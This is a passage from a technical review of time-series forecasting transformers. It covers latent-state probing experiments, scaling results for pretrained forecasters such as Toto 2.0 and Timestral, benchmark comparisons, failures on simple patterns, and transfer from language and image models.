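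Training made a clear difference only when the symbols showed the hidden state moderately well. When the symbols were clear, an untrained network already sorted them well, and when they barely showed the state, nothing recovered it. With clear symbols, swapping in a vector from a different hidden state changed the output much more than swapping in one from the same state. With unclear symbols, it changed the output by almost nothing.

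Every model came within 0.02 nats of the best possible prediction loss, even in the hardest case. Ambiguous symbols hardly move the belief, so a model can probably get that close without tracking the state. A model that forecasts noisy electricity data could also score well without representing the regime, because the regime would improve its forecasts too little to be worth learning.

Real text is closer to the moderate case. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) hid a variable with eight states in ordinary-looking documents and trained a model on them. The best layer's vectors explained about half the variation in beliefs about the state (R² of 0.49). Predictions of the state from those vectors were correct 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer.

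### Hidden states in numeric series

Most of these experiments use symbols, and in the few that use numbers, less of the success can be credited to the transformer. When a hidden state changes linearly and the sensor adds Gaussian noise, the best estimate comes from a Kalman filter, which is a weighted sum of past measurements. *Two-Layer Linear Auto-Regressive Models Estimate Latent States* (2026) shows that a model with two linear layers and no attention learns these estimates with an average R² of 0.999. Estimating this kind of hidden state doesn't require a deep network, even though the state is a real property of the system that no single measurement shows.

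A transformer can outperform a Kalman filter when measurements depend nonlinearly on the state. In *Nonlinear Dynamic Factor Analysis With a Transformer Network* (2026), a transformer did worse than the filter on a fully linear process in all but one of ten training runs, but beat it by 25% on a process with nonlinear measurements.

*Emergent Latent-State Computation under Stochastic Volatility* (2026) studied a series whose hidden state follows a cycle and sets the size of the random swings. When the cycle was 178 or 365 steps long, a linear probe could read the state after the embedding and a rescaling step, before any attention. Attention mattered only when the cycle was 30 steps long, and a second layer added little.

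Depth has a clearer role when a model must learn the process from its input alone. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes a construction in which a transformer estimates the needed probabilities from counts in its context, then combines t updates in a binary tree. The number of layers grows with log t, so a thousand updates need about ten rounds of combination. These layers divide up a long calculation, and the stretches of time they combine have no meaning of their own.

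### What separates these signals from electricity and traffic

Speech, simulated chaos and benchmark series differ in several ways at once, and only some of the differences have an experiment of their own.

| | Speech (wav2vec 2.0) | Chaotic systems (Panda) | Road traffic benchmark | Did a study vary it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | 55 billion readings in 960 hours | about 82 million time steps | about 11 million readings | partly |
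| Sampling density | about 1,300 readings in a sound of 80 milliseconds | about 100 per cycle | 24 per daily cycle | no |
| Noise | clear audiobook recordings | none in training | accidents, weather, sensor faults | yes, but with symbols |
| What generated the numbers | sounds, words, sentences | a few equations | daily routines and chance events | not with numbers |

The best-supported explanation is the amount of data. Pasad and colleagues' two 24-layer models differed in training data, and Lai and colleagues varied the number of systems while keeping the amount of data constant. Neither experiment used electricity or traffic data. Counting readings also exaggerates how much larger the speech dataset is than the traffic one, because neighbouring audio readings are nearly identical. The 960 hours of speech are about 5,000 times as large as the traffic training set when counted in readings,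 but about 130 times as large when counted in tokens.

None of these studies varied sampling density alone. Denser sampling would also not help electricity data the way it helps speech, because two years of demand contain only about 730 examples of a day and 104 of a week, whether a meter records every hour or every second.

Abdullah X's experiment isolates how clearly observations reveal a state, but its observations are symbols. Panda's training data contain no noise. Its success on real recordings suggests that some noise is tolerable, but those recordings came from laboratory systems with known dynamics, not from systems influenced by thousands of factors.

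Experiments with artificial grammars isolate the effect of hierarchy in symbols. Comparing wav2vec 2.0 with a traffic forecaster does not isolate it in physical signals, because the models also differ in their input layers and training objectives. wav2vec 2.0 learns to pick out a masked sound, while the forecaster minimises squared error. A cleaner experiment would cut speech recordings into phones, shuffle them, and train the same model on the shuffled audio. Shuffling would remove the words but leave the readings, sampling rate, noise and volume almost unchanged, so any layered structure the model still learned could not come from words.

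## What pretraining at scale has gained

Pretrained forecasters have improved a great deal since 2024, but only a small part of the improvement comes from size. If a shortage of data and computation were what held forecasting transformers back, large pretrained forecasters should be far ahead of small ones.

### How developers train them, and on how much

A time series foundation model trains on windows from many unrelated series, each rescaled to a common range and cut into patches. In the recipe that TimesFM-3 and Datadog's Toto 2.0 share, training hides runs of neighbouring patches and the model fills them in. To forecast, the model appends hidden patches for the future and fills them all in one pass. For each future step it gives nine quantiles, values that the outcome should fall below 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the time. The loss for quantile τ is

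$$\rho_\tau(y,q)=(y-q)\,\big(\tau-\mathbf{1}[y<q]\big)$$

where y is the outcome, q is the forecast, and the last term is 1 if y is below q and 0 otherwise. For the 90% quantile, a forecast of 8 costs 1.8 if the outcome is 10 but only 0.2 if it is 6. Training therefore raises the forecast until only about one outcome in ten exceeds it.

Sen and Zhou (2024) reported in *A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting* that the first TimesFM trained on 100 billion readings. Google Research reports more than 1 trillion, including synthetic series, for TimesFM-3, which has 330 million parameters. The largest total is 5.04 trillion, which Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (2026) reported in *Toto 2.0* for their bigger models. That is 600,500 training steps times 64 samples of 32 series with 4,096 readings each, so it is the number of readings processed and may include repeats.

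Meta trained the Llama 3.1 language models on about 15 trillion tokens. Toto trained on 5.04 trillion readings, which make about 157 billion tokens at 32 readings to a patch, roughly a hundredth as many. Of those readings, 57.5% are synthetic and the rest are Datadog's measurements of computer systems. Khwaja and colleagues left out public time series because adding them made the forecasts worse in their search for the best mixture. Developers can generate as much synthetic data as they like, but it contains only the kinds of pattern built into the generator, such as trends, sudden changes and long-range dependence.

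Parallel training also saves less time for time series than for language. Toto's window of 4,096 readings is only 128 patches, so a recurrent network would need 128 successive steps, whereas language models commonly train on passages of thousands of tokens. Some competitive forecasters can be trained on very little hardware. *Olivia* (Fei, Yi and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 5.1 million parameters in about seven and a half hours on two consumer graphics cards. *Tiny-TSM* (Birkel, 2025) trained one with 23 million parameters in under a week on a single data-centre processor, and reports that it often beat much larger models.

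### What a larger model buys

Earlier families of pretrained forecasters did not reliably improve with size. In Fei and colleagues' tests on weather data, Moirai's average squared error rose from 0.267 for the small version to 0.477 for the large one. Its average absolute error fell from 0.306 to 0.289, so the large version was usually closer but sometimes missed badly.

Poor tuning may explain some of this unevenness. The best learning rate can change tenfold between a narrow network and a wide one, and tuning a huge model directly takes a lot of compute. Khwaja and colleagues scaled the weights so that the best learning rate stays the same at every width. They tuned a model with 10 million parameters, then used the same settings to train models of five sizes, from 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters. The table shows four of them. A rank is a model's average position among its competitors,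 so lower is better. BOOM is Datadog's own benchmark of computer-system data.

| Parameters | Layers | Readings processed | CRPS rank, GIFT-Eval | CRPS rank, BOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million | 6 | 3.40 trillion | 26.8 | 5.53 |
| 313 million | 24 | 5.04 trillion | 21.4 | 4.26 |
| 1 billion | 36 | 5.04 trillion | 21.1 | 3.96 |
| 2.5 billion | 48 | 5.04 trillion | 20.3 | 3.88 |

Every increase in model size improved both ranks, but the biggest improvement came between 22 million and 313 million parameters, where the amount of data also grew by half. Among the three largest models, which had the same data, an eightfold increase in size gained about one place on GIFT-Eval. On TIME, a benchmark of recent datasets that are unlikely to be in anyone's training data, the 313-million-parameter model ranked ahead of the 1-billion one and had the lowest MASE in the family. Ranks can also exaggerate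 differences between models, because small changes in error can reorder models whose errors are nearly equal.

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models*, measured errors instead. They ran 21 existing models on 23 tasks from GIFT-Eval, varying the length of the input and the forecast as well as the choice of model, which gave 18,768 results. They divided each model's MASE by that of repeating the last season, so a score below 1 beats that simple rule. The curve they fitted is

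$$\log R = 0.9658 + 0.0429\log H - 0.3621\log L - 0.001846\,\log N\log L + 0.02222\,(\log L)^2$$

where R is the relative error, H is the number of steps to forecast, L is the number of past readings, N is the number of parameters in millions, and the logarithms are natural.

With 4,096 past readings, the formula gives a 3.5% lower error for a model ten times as large. With 512 readings, the reduction is only 2.6%, since a short history gives a large model less information to use. The largest Toto 2.0 model is 600 times the size of the smallest, and its error is about 9% lower. A model with 100 million parameters gets the same 9% reduction by using 4,096 past readings instead of 512. Longer histories stop helping a model of that size at about 4,200 readings.

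For comparison, Kaplan and others found in 2020 that making a language model ten times as large lowered its prediction loss by about 16%. The language and forecasting losses are in different units, and each includes some unavoidable error, so the ratio between 16% and 3.5% means little. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that extra parameters do less for forecasting.

Dai and colleagues tested the formula by refitting it without Toto 2.0 and predicting how Toto's error would fall with size. Averaged over forecast lengths, the predictions were off by 1.09% and 1.50% at the two input lengths. This is a fairly easy test, because a flat line through a curve that falls by 9% would be off by about 3%. Before averaging, the predictions were off by 11.5%. The 21 models also differ in training data, design and age, so some of the gains that the formula links to size may have come from those differences.

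Fei and colleagues kept their model, Olivia, at 5.1 million parameters and increased the amount of pretraining data. On weather and traffic, its error fell at first and then rose. In a separate test, going from two layers to four improved forecasts on electricity and traffic, but adding more layers made them slightly worse. They suggest that larger collections bring in series with conflicting patterns, which a small model may not have the capacity to learn.

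Limited model capacity can't be the whole explanation. The smallest Toto 2.0 has only 4 million parameters and processed 3.40 trillion readings, while Olivia's whole dataset contains 67 million. Khwaja and colleagues report that the model had converged by the end of training and don't report any decline. It ranked just ahead of Chronos-2 on BOOM. The mixture of data therefore probably matters more than the amount. Lai and colleagues' results on variety in simulated chaotic systems also support this.

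### The benchmarks in autumn 2026

Three developers in turn ranked their own models first among pretrained forecasters in 2026.

| Model | Month | Parameters of largest version | Where its developer ranked it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toto 2.0 | June | 2.5 billion | GIFT-Eval, TIME, BOOM |
| TimesFM-3 | August | 330 million | GIFT-Eval, TIME, fev-bench |
| Timestral | October | 209 million | GIFT-Eval, TIME, fev-bench |

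Each new leading model was smaller than the one before. According to Mistral's *Introducing Timestral* (2026), the company pretrained Timestral on synthetic series and released it in four sizes. Le Fil IA's *Mistral AI lance Timestral, une famille de modèles de prévision* (2026) reports a tiny lead on GIFT-Eval, with a MASE of 0.658 against 0.661 for t0-gamma. On TIME, Timestral's CRPS is 0.522, 2% lower than the 0.532 of the largest Toto, which has twelve times as many parameters.

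Scores elsewhere are just as close. In one developer's table, a model with 2.45 billion parameters has an error of 0.4759 and one with 82.5 million has an error of 0.4781. The larger model's error is about 0.5% lower, at about 30 times the size. Both still have roughly half the error of a forecast that repeats the last season.

*Mistral's Timestral is #1 by 0.003 MASE* (slabb, 2026) reports a developer's test of Timestral on fresh weather data from Paris. Given one summer of history, the largest version lost to a rule that repeats yesterday's values. Given three years, it beat every alternative by a third, and the 5-million-parameter version did as well as the one with 209 million. This is a single informal test, but it fits Dai and colleagues' finding that a longer history can help as much as a much larger model.

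Pretraining clearly helps in one respect, because these models forecast series they never trained on. The table below compares two of them with DLinear, which Zeng and colleagues trained separately on each dataset. The scores are MSEs for 96-step forecasts. DLinear received 336 past readings as input, and the pretrained models received 512.

| Dataset | DLinear, trained on it | Olivia, 5.1 million parameters | Sundial, 128 million |
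|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.375 | 0.370 | 0.420 |
| Weather | 0.176 | 0.169 | 0.202 |
| Electricity | 0.140 | 0.158 | 0.135 |
| Traffic | 0.410 | 0.432 | 0.509 |

So a good pretrained model can match a linear model trained on the target dataset, without having trained on that dataset itself. This is useful for anyone with a new series and little history. But it is a modest gain from training on billions of readings, and the larger of the two pretrained models did worse on three of the four datasets.

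Critics doubt that one model can serve every domain. Two of the researchers behind the scaling law had argued earlier in 2026 that universal forecasters rest on a category error. Heartbeats, electricity demand and exchange rates have different causes, so there may be no common knowledge to transfer. The best evidence against this view is Toto 2.0, which led on a benchmark that includes retail, weather and finance after training only on computer measurements and synthetic series. Some general skill at continuing series evidently transfers, though it may be little more than recognising trends, cycles and sudden changes.

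Dai and colleagues also compared pretrained models with DLinear and PatchTST, giving all of them the same amount of history. DLinear and PatchTST trained on it, while the pretrained models read it as input. With 1,024 readings and a 96-step forecast, DLinear's error was 1.042 times that of repeating the last season, and PatchTST's was 0.885 times. With 8,192 readings, these ratios fell to 0.931 and 0.833. The average pretrained model did better in every comparison, although its lead over PatchTST shrank as the history grew.

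The design favours the pretrained models in one way, because after training, DLinear and PatchTST could use only the last 96 readings for each forecast, which is less than a week of hourly data. Fine-tuning TimesFM 2.5 on each task cut its error by 14.7%, about four times the reduction that the researchers' formula gives for a model ten times larger.

### Recurrent networks keep up

Recurrent forecasters remain competitive with transformers, which suggests that parallel training is not essential. Auer, Podest and colleagues (2025) built the forecaster TiRex on xLSTM, a modern recurrent network, and noted that transformers often fall short of expectations in forecasting. Its successor, *TiRex-2* (Podest, Pichler and colleagues, 2026), still uses xLSTM layers to carry a summary of each series from patch to patch, and adds attention only to exchange information between series. For a single series,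 the model skips the attention layers and uses 38.4 million of its 82.5 million parameters.

On GIFT-Eval, TiRex-2 beat Chronos-2 when both were trained on the same data. On fev-bench, Chronos-2 stayed ahead, with 2.2 times as many parameters on average. A transformer may therefore have some advantage where related series matter, but nothing suggests that attention over time is necessary.

The recurrent design also needs less computation on live data. When a new patch arrives, TiRex-2 updates its summary with a fixed amount of computation. A transformer has to compare it with all the earlier patches, so the computation grows with the length of the history. Podest and colleagues fed their model 32 million time steps one after another and found no sign that its forecasts drifted.

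*FlowState* (Graf, Ortner and colleagues, 2025) is another alternative. It replaces attention with a state space model, which also carries a running state, and adjusts its internal time scale to the sampling rate. A day is 24 readings in hourly data and 96 in quarter-hourly data, but a model that can rescale time needs to learn the shape of a daily cycle only once. This lets it handle patterns at several time scales directly, without building up levels of description.

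### Failures on simple patterns

A model with high average scores can still forecast poorly on series that a linear rule would continue exactly. Khwaja and colleagues had their models extend a sum of three cycles, with periods of 500, 100 and 20 steps. The 4-million-parameter model's forecasts became flat or noisy past its training length. The larger models kept the pattern for longer, but even the largest had lost some of it 8,192 steps ahead. A linear rule with a single weight, which copies the value from 500 steps earlier, would continue this series exactly.

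Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made such tests systematic in *Foundations without Fundamentals*. Their benchmark, SimpleTimeBench, has 28 kinds of artificial series, including straight lines, staircases, sine waves, random noise and random walks. They ran Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto on it without further training. Chronos-2 did best and handled many of the series well, but all three models had the same weaknesses.

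On trends and cycles, the models' forecasts were biased towards the historical average and understated movement, most visibly in exponential growth. One score compares the movement in the real series with that in the forecast, and should be 1. On these series it averaged 1.90 for Chronos-2, 1.88 for Toto and 2.20 for Moirai.

Forecasting exponential growth takes very little computation. If a series runs 1, 2, 4, 8, the next value is 8²/4 = 16, because the last ratio repeats. The difficulty may come from rescaling, which squeezes the known values into a standard range while the right forecast lies far outside it. Fine-tuning Chronos-2 on exponential series alone cut its error by more than half, so rescaling doesn't make the task impossible. Training data may also contribute to the difficulty. *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* estimates that almost half of the datasets used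 to train two such models probably have cycles, and the published examples of synthetic data also tend to have them.

One test adds a second series that is an exact copy of the first, shifted so that it already contains the future values. To predict the first series, a model only has to find the shift and copy the values. On random walks, which are otherwise unpredictable, the extra series barely helped Chronos-2. Its error relative to repeating the last value fell from 1.02 to 0.98, whereas copying would have brought it close to zero.

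The shift is a good example of a useful intermediate representation because the model has to compare the two histories to work it out, and the forecast depends on it. Garcia and Remy's transformer failed a similar test, in which targets followed yesterday's values of other series. Fine-tuning Chronos-2 on series with such copies lowered its error by 17% to 24%, depending on the measure, so the architecture can use such copies to some extent.

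Ghoroghchian and colleagues then fine-tuned Chronos-2 on all 28 kinds of series together. The median gains were only 4.6% on one measure and 1.4% on two others, and the model improved on some tasks at the expense of others. They suspect that the architecture can't hold all these skills at once, although they say longer or different fine-tuning might fix the problem. They tested only one procedure on one model, which is weak evidence for an architectural limit.

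The weakness also appears in real measurements. One test was to forecast the flow of the Delaware River using readings from a gauge 100 miles away. Changes in the water level at the two sites are about 14 hours apart. A second test gave the forecaster NVIDIA's actual future share price. This test is artificial, but it shows whether a model can use an obvious clue. The table gives the MASE.

| Model | River, own past only | River, with second gauge | Share price, own past only | Share price, with future price |
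|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear, 840 parameters | 8.82 | 6.69 | 11.29 | 4.29 |
| Chronos-2 | 7.16 | 6.74 | 10.56 | 9.90 |

Chronos-2 forecast better than DLinear from a series' own past, so pretraining had taught it something. DLinear used the second series far better after a few minutes of training on an ordinary processor. On the river data, the two models forecast equally well overall.

More varied training data may remedy this. Podest and colleagues argue that a model learns to use related series only if its training data contain many kinds of dependence between them. They combine single series into artificial groups in which some series drive others, and each kind of dependence they added measurably improved TiRex-2. Google Research shows TimesFM-3 raising a sales forecast by about 20% on days with planned promotions. In that example, the promotion affects sales on the same day, so the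 model doesn't have to work out a delay.

### Borrowing from language and image models

If layers trained on text or photographs had learned general abstractions, forecasters could reuse them. Several methods turn patches of a time series into vectors of the size a language model expects, pass them through the model's pretrained layers, and train a new output layer to produce the forecast. In 2024, Tan and colleagues removed the language model from such forecasters or replaced it with a basic attention layer. In most cases the forecasts were as good or better.

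This is good evidence that the language model added nothing on those datasets. It is weaker evidence that language models can't help with forecasting in general, because almost any reasonable forecaster scores about the same on these standard benchmarks, which leaves little room for a borrowed representation to improve the score.

Fei and colleagues gave each model only 10% of the usual training data, which should make outside knowledge matter more. On most datasets, Olivia beat three forecasters built on language models. Olivia was pretrained on 67 million readings and the others on text, so the result shows which kind of pretraining helps more, but not whether a forecaster does better with a language model than without one.

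Image models have transferred better. VisionTS cuts a series into whole periods, such as days, and lays them side by side as the columns of a picture. It hides the right-hand side, which stands for the future, and gives the picture to a transformer pretrained to fill in missing parts of photographs. The filled-in columns are the forecast. With no training on time series, VisionTS did as well as or better than the foundation models available when it appeared in 2024.

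The image model probably helps with forecasting because it can continue a texture. Its knowledge of objects can't help, because these pictures contain none. In a picture laid out by days, the pixel to the left holds the same hour of the previous day, so extending a horizontal stripe repeats the daily cycle. The layout supplies the period, which a forecaster would otherwise have to work out. Success here shows that forecasting can draw on a general skill from another domain, though that skill probably belongs to the lower levels of an image model.

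### Better forecasts and richer representations

Benchmark scores, scaling curves and transfer tests all measure how well a model forecasts. A model can forecast better because it matches the scale of a series more closely, copies from a longer history, or has learned a greater variety of shapes, and none of these requires more abstract intermediate representations. The scaling studies did not compare the intermediate representations of small and large models in the same family. Toto 2.0's largest version has twelve times as many layers as its smallest, but it is also eight times as wide, so its gains can't be credited to depth. The earlier finding that pretrained forecasters lose little accuracy when researchers remove some of their middle layers is another reason to be cautious about inferring better representations from better forecasts.

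Dai and colleagues looked inside one forecaster, TimesFM 2.5, to find out whether it extracts the rule behind a series. They generated series under pairs of opposite rules. In the simplest pair, each value leans slightly towards the previous one under one rule and slightly away from it under the other. The last 96 readings were identical under both rules, so only the earlier history showed which rule applied.

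The researchers then ran four other series that followed the same rule through the model and recorded how its internal state differed when it was given 512 readings rather than only the last 96. They added this difference to the model's state while it forecast a new series from 96 readings. In a second test, the model had all 512 readings, but they replaced the part of its state that reflected the longer history, then added the difference from the other series. The table gives the error relative to a naive forecast, with zero matching the best possible prediction.

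| Rule | 96 readings | 96 readings, state added | 512 readings | 512 readings, state erased | 512 readings, state restored from other series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on last value | 0.263 | 0.242 | 0.177 | 0.240 | 0.212 |
| Depends on value eight steps back | 0.270 | 0.251 | 0.197 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| Changes at a threshold | 0.302 | 0.279 | 0.250 | 0.284 | 0.262 |

Adding the state lowered the error by 7.5% on average, and restoring it after it was erased undid about 42% of the damage. States from series with the same rule worked better than states from series with the opposite rule in every condition, so the effect doesn't come only from a longer history. In Chronos-2, restoring the state also helped, but adding it to a short input made almost no difference.

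This is some of the strongest evidence that a pretrained forecaster forms a useful intermediate representation. The rule is hard to read from the raw numbers, the model represents it in a form that applies to other series, and the forecast changes when researchers change that representation. The result fits Wu and colleagues' proof that transformers can estimate the coefficients of a series as they process it. But the rule is a property of the whole series, not one level of a hierarchy, and the model represents it imperfectly. In the setting that the researchers checked, an ideal observer that knew the family of rules and their strength could identify the rule from the same 512 readings and forecast with an error below 0.001.
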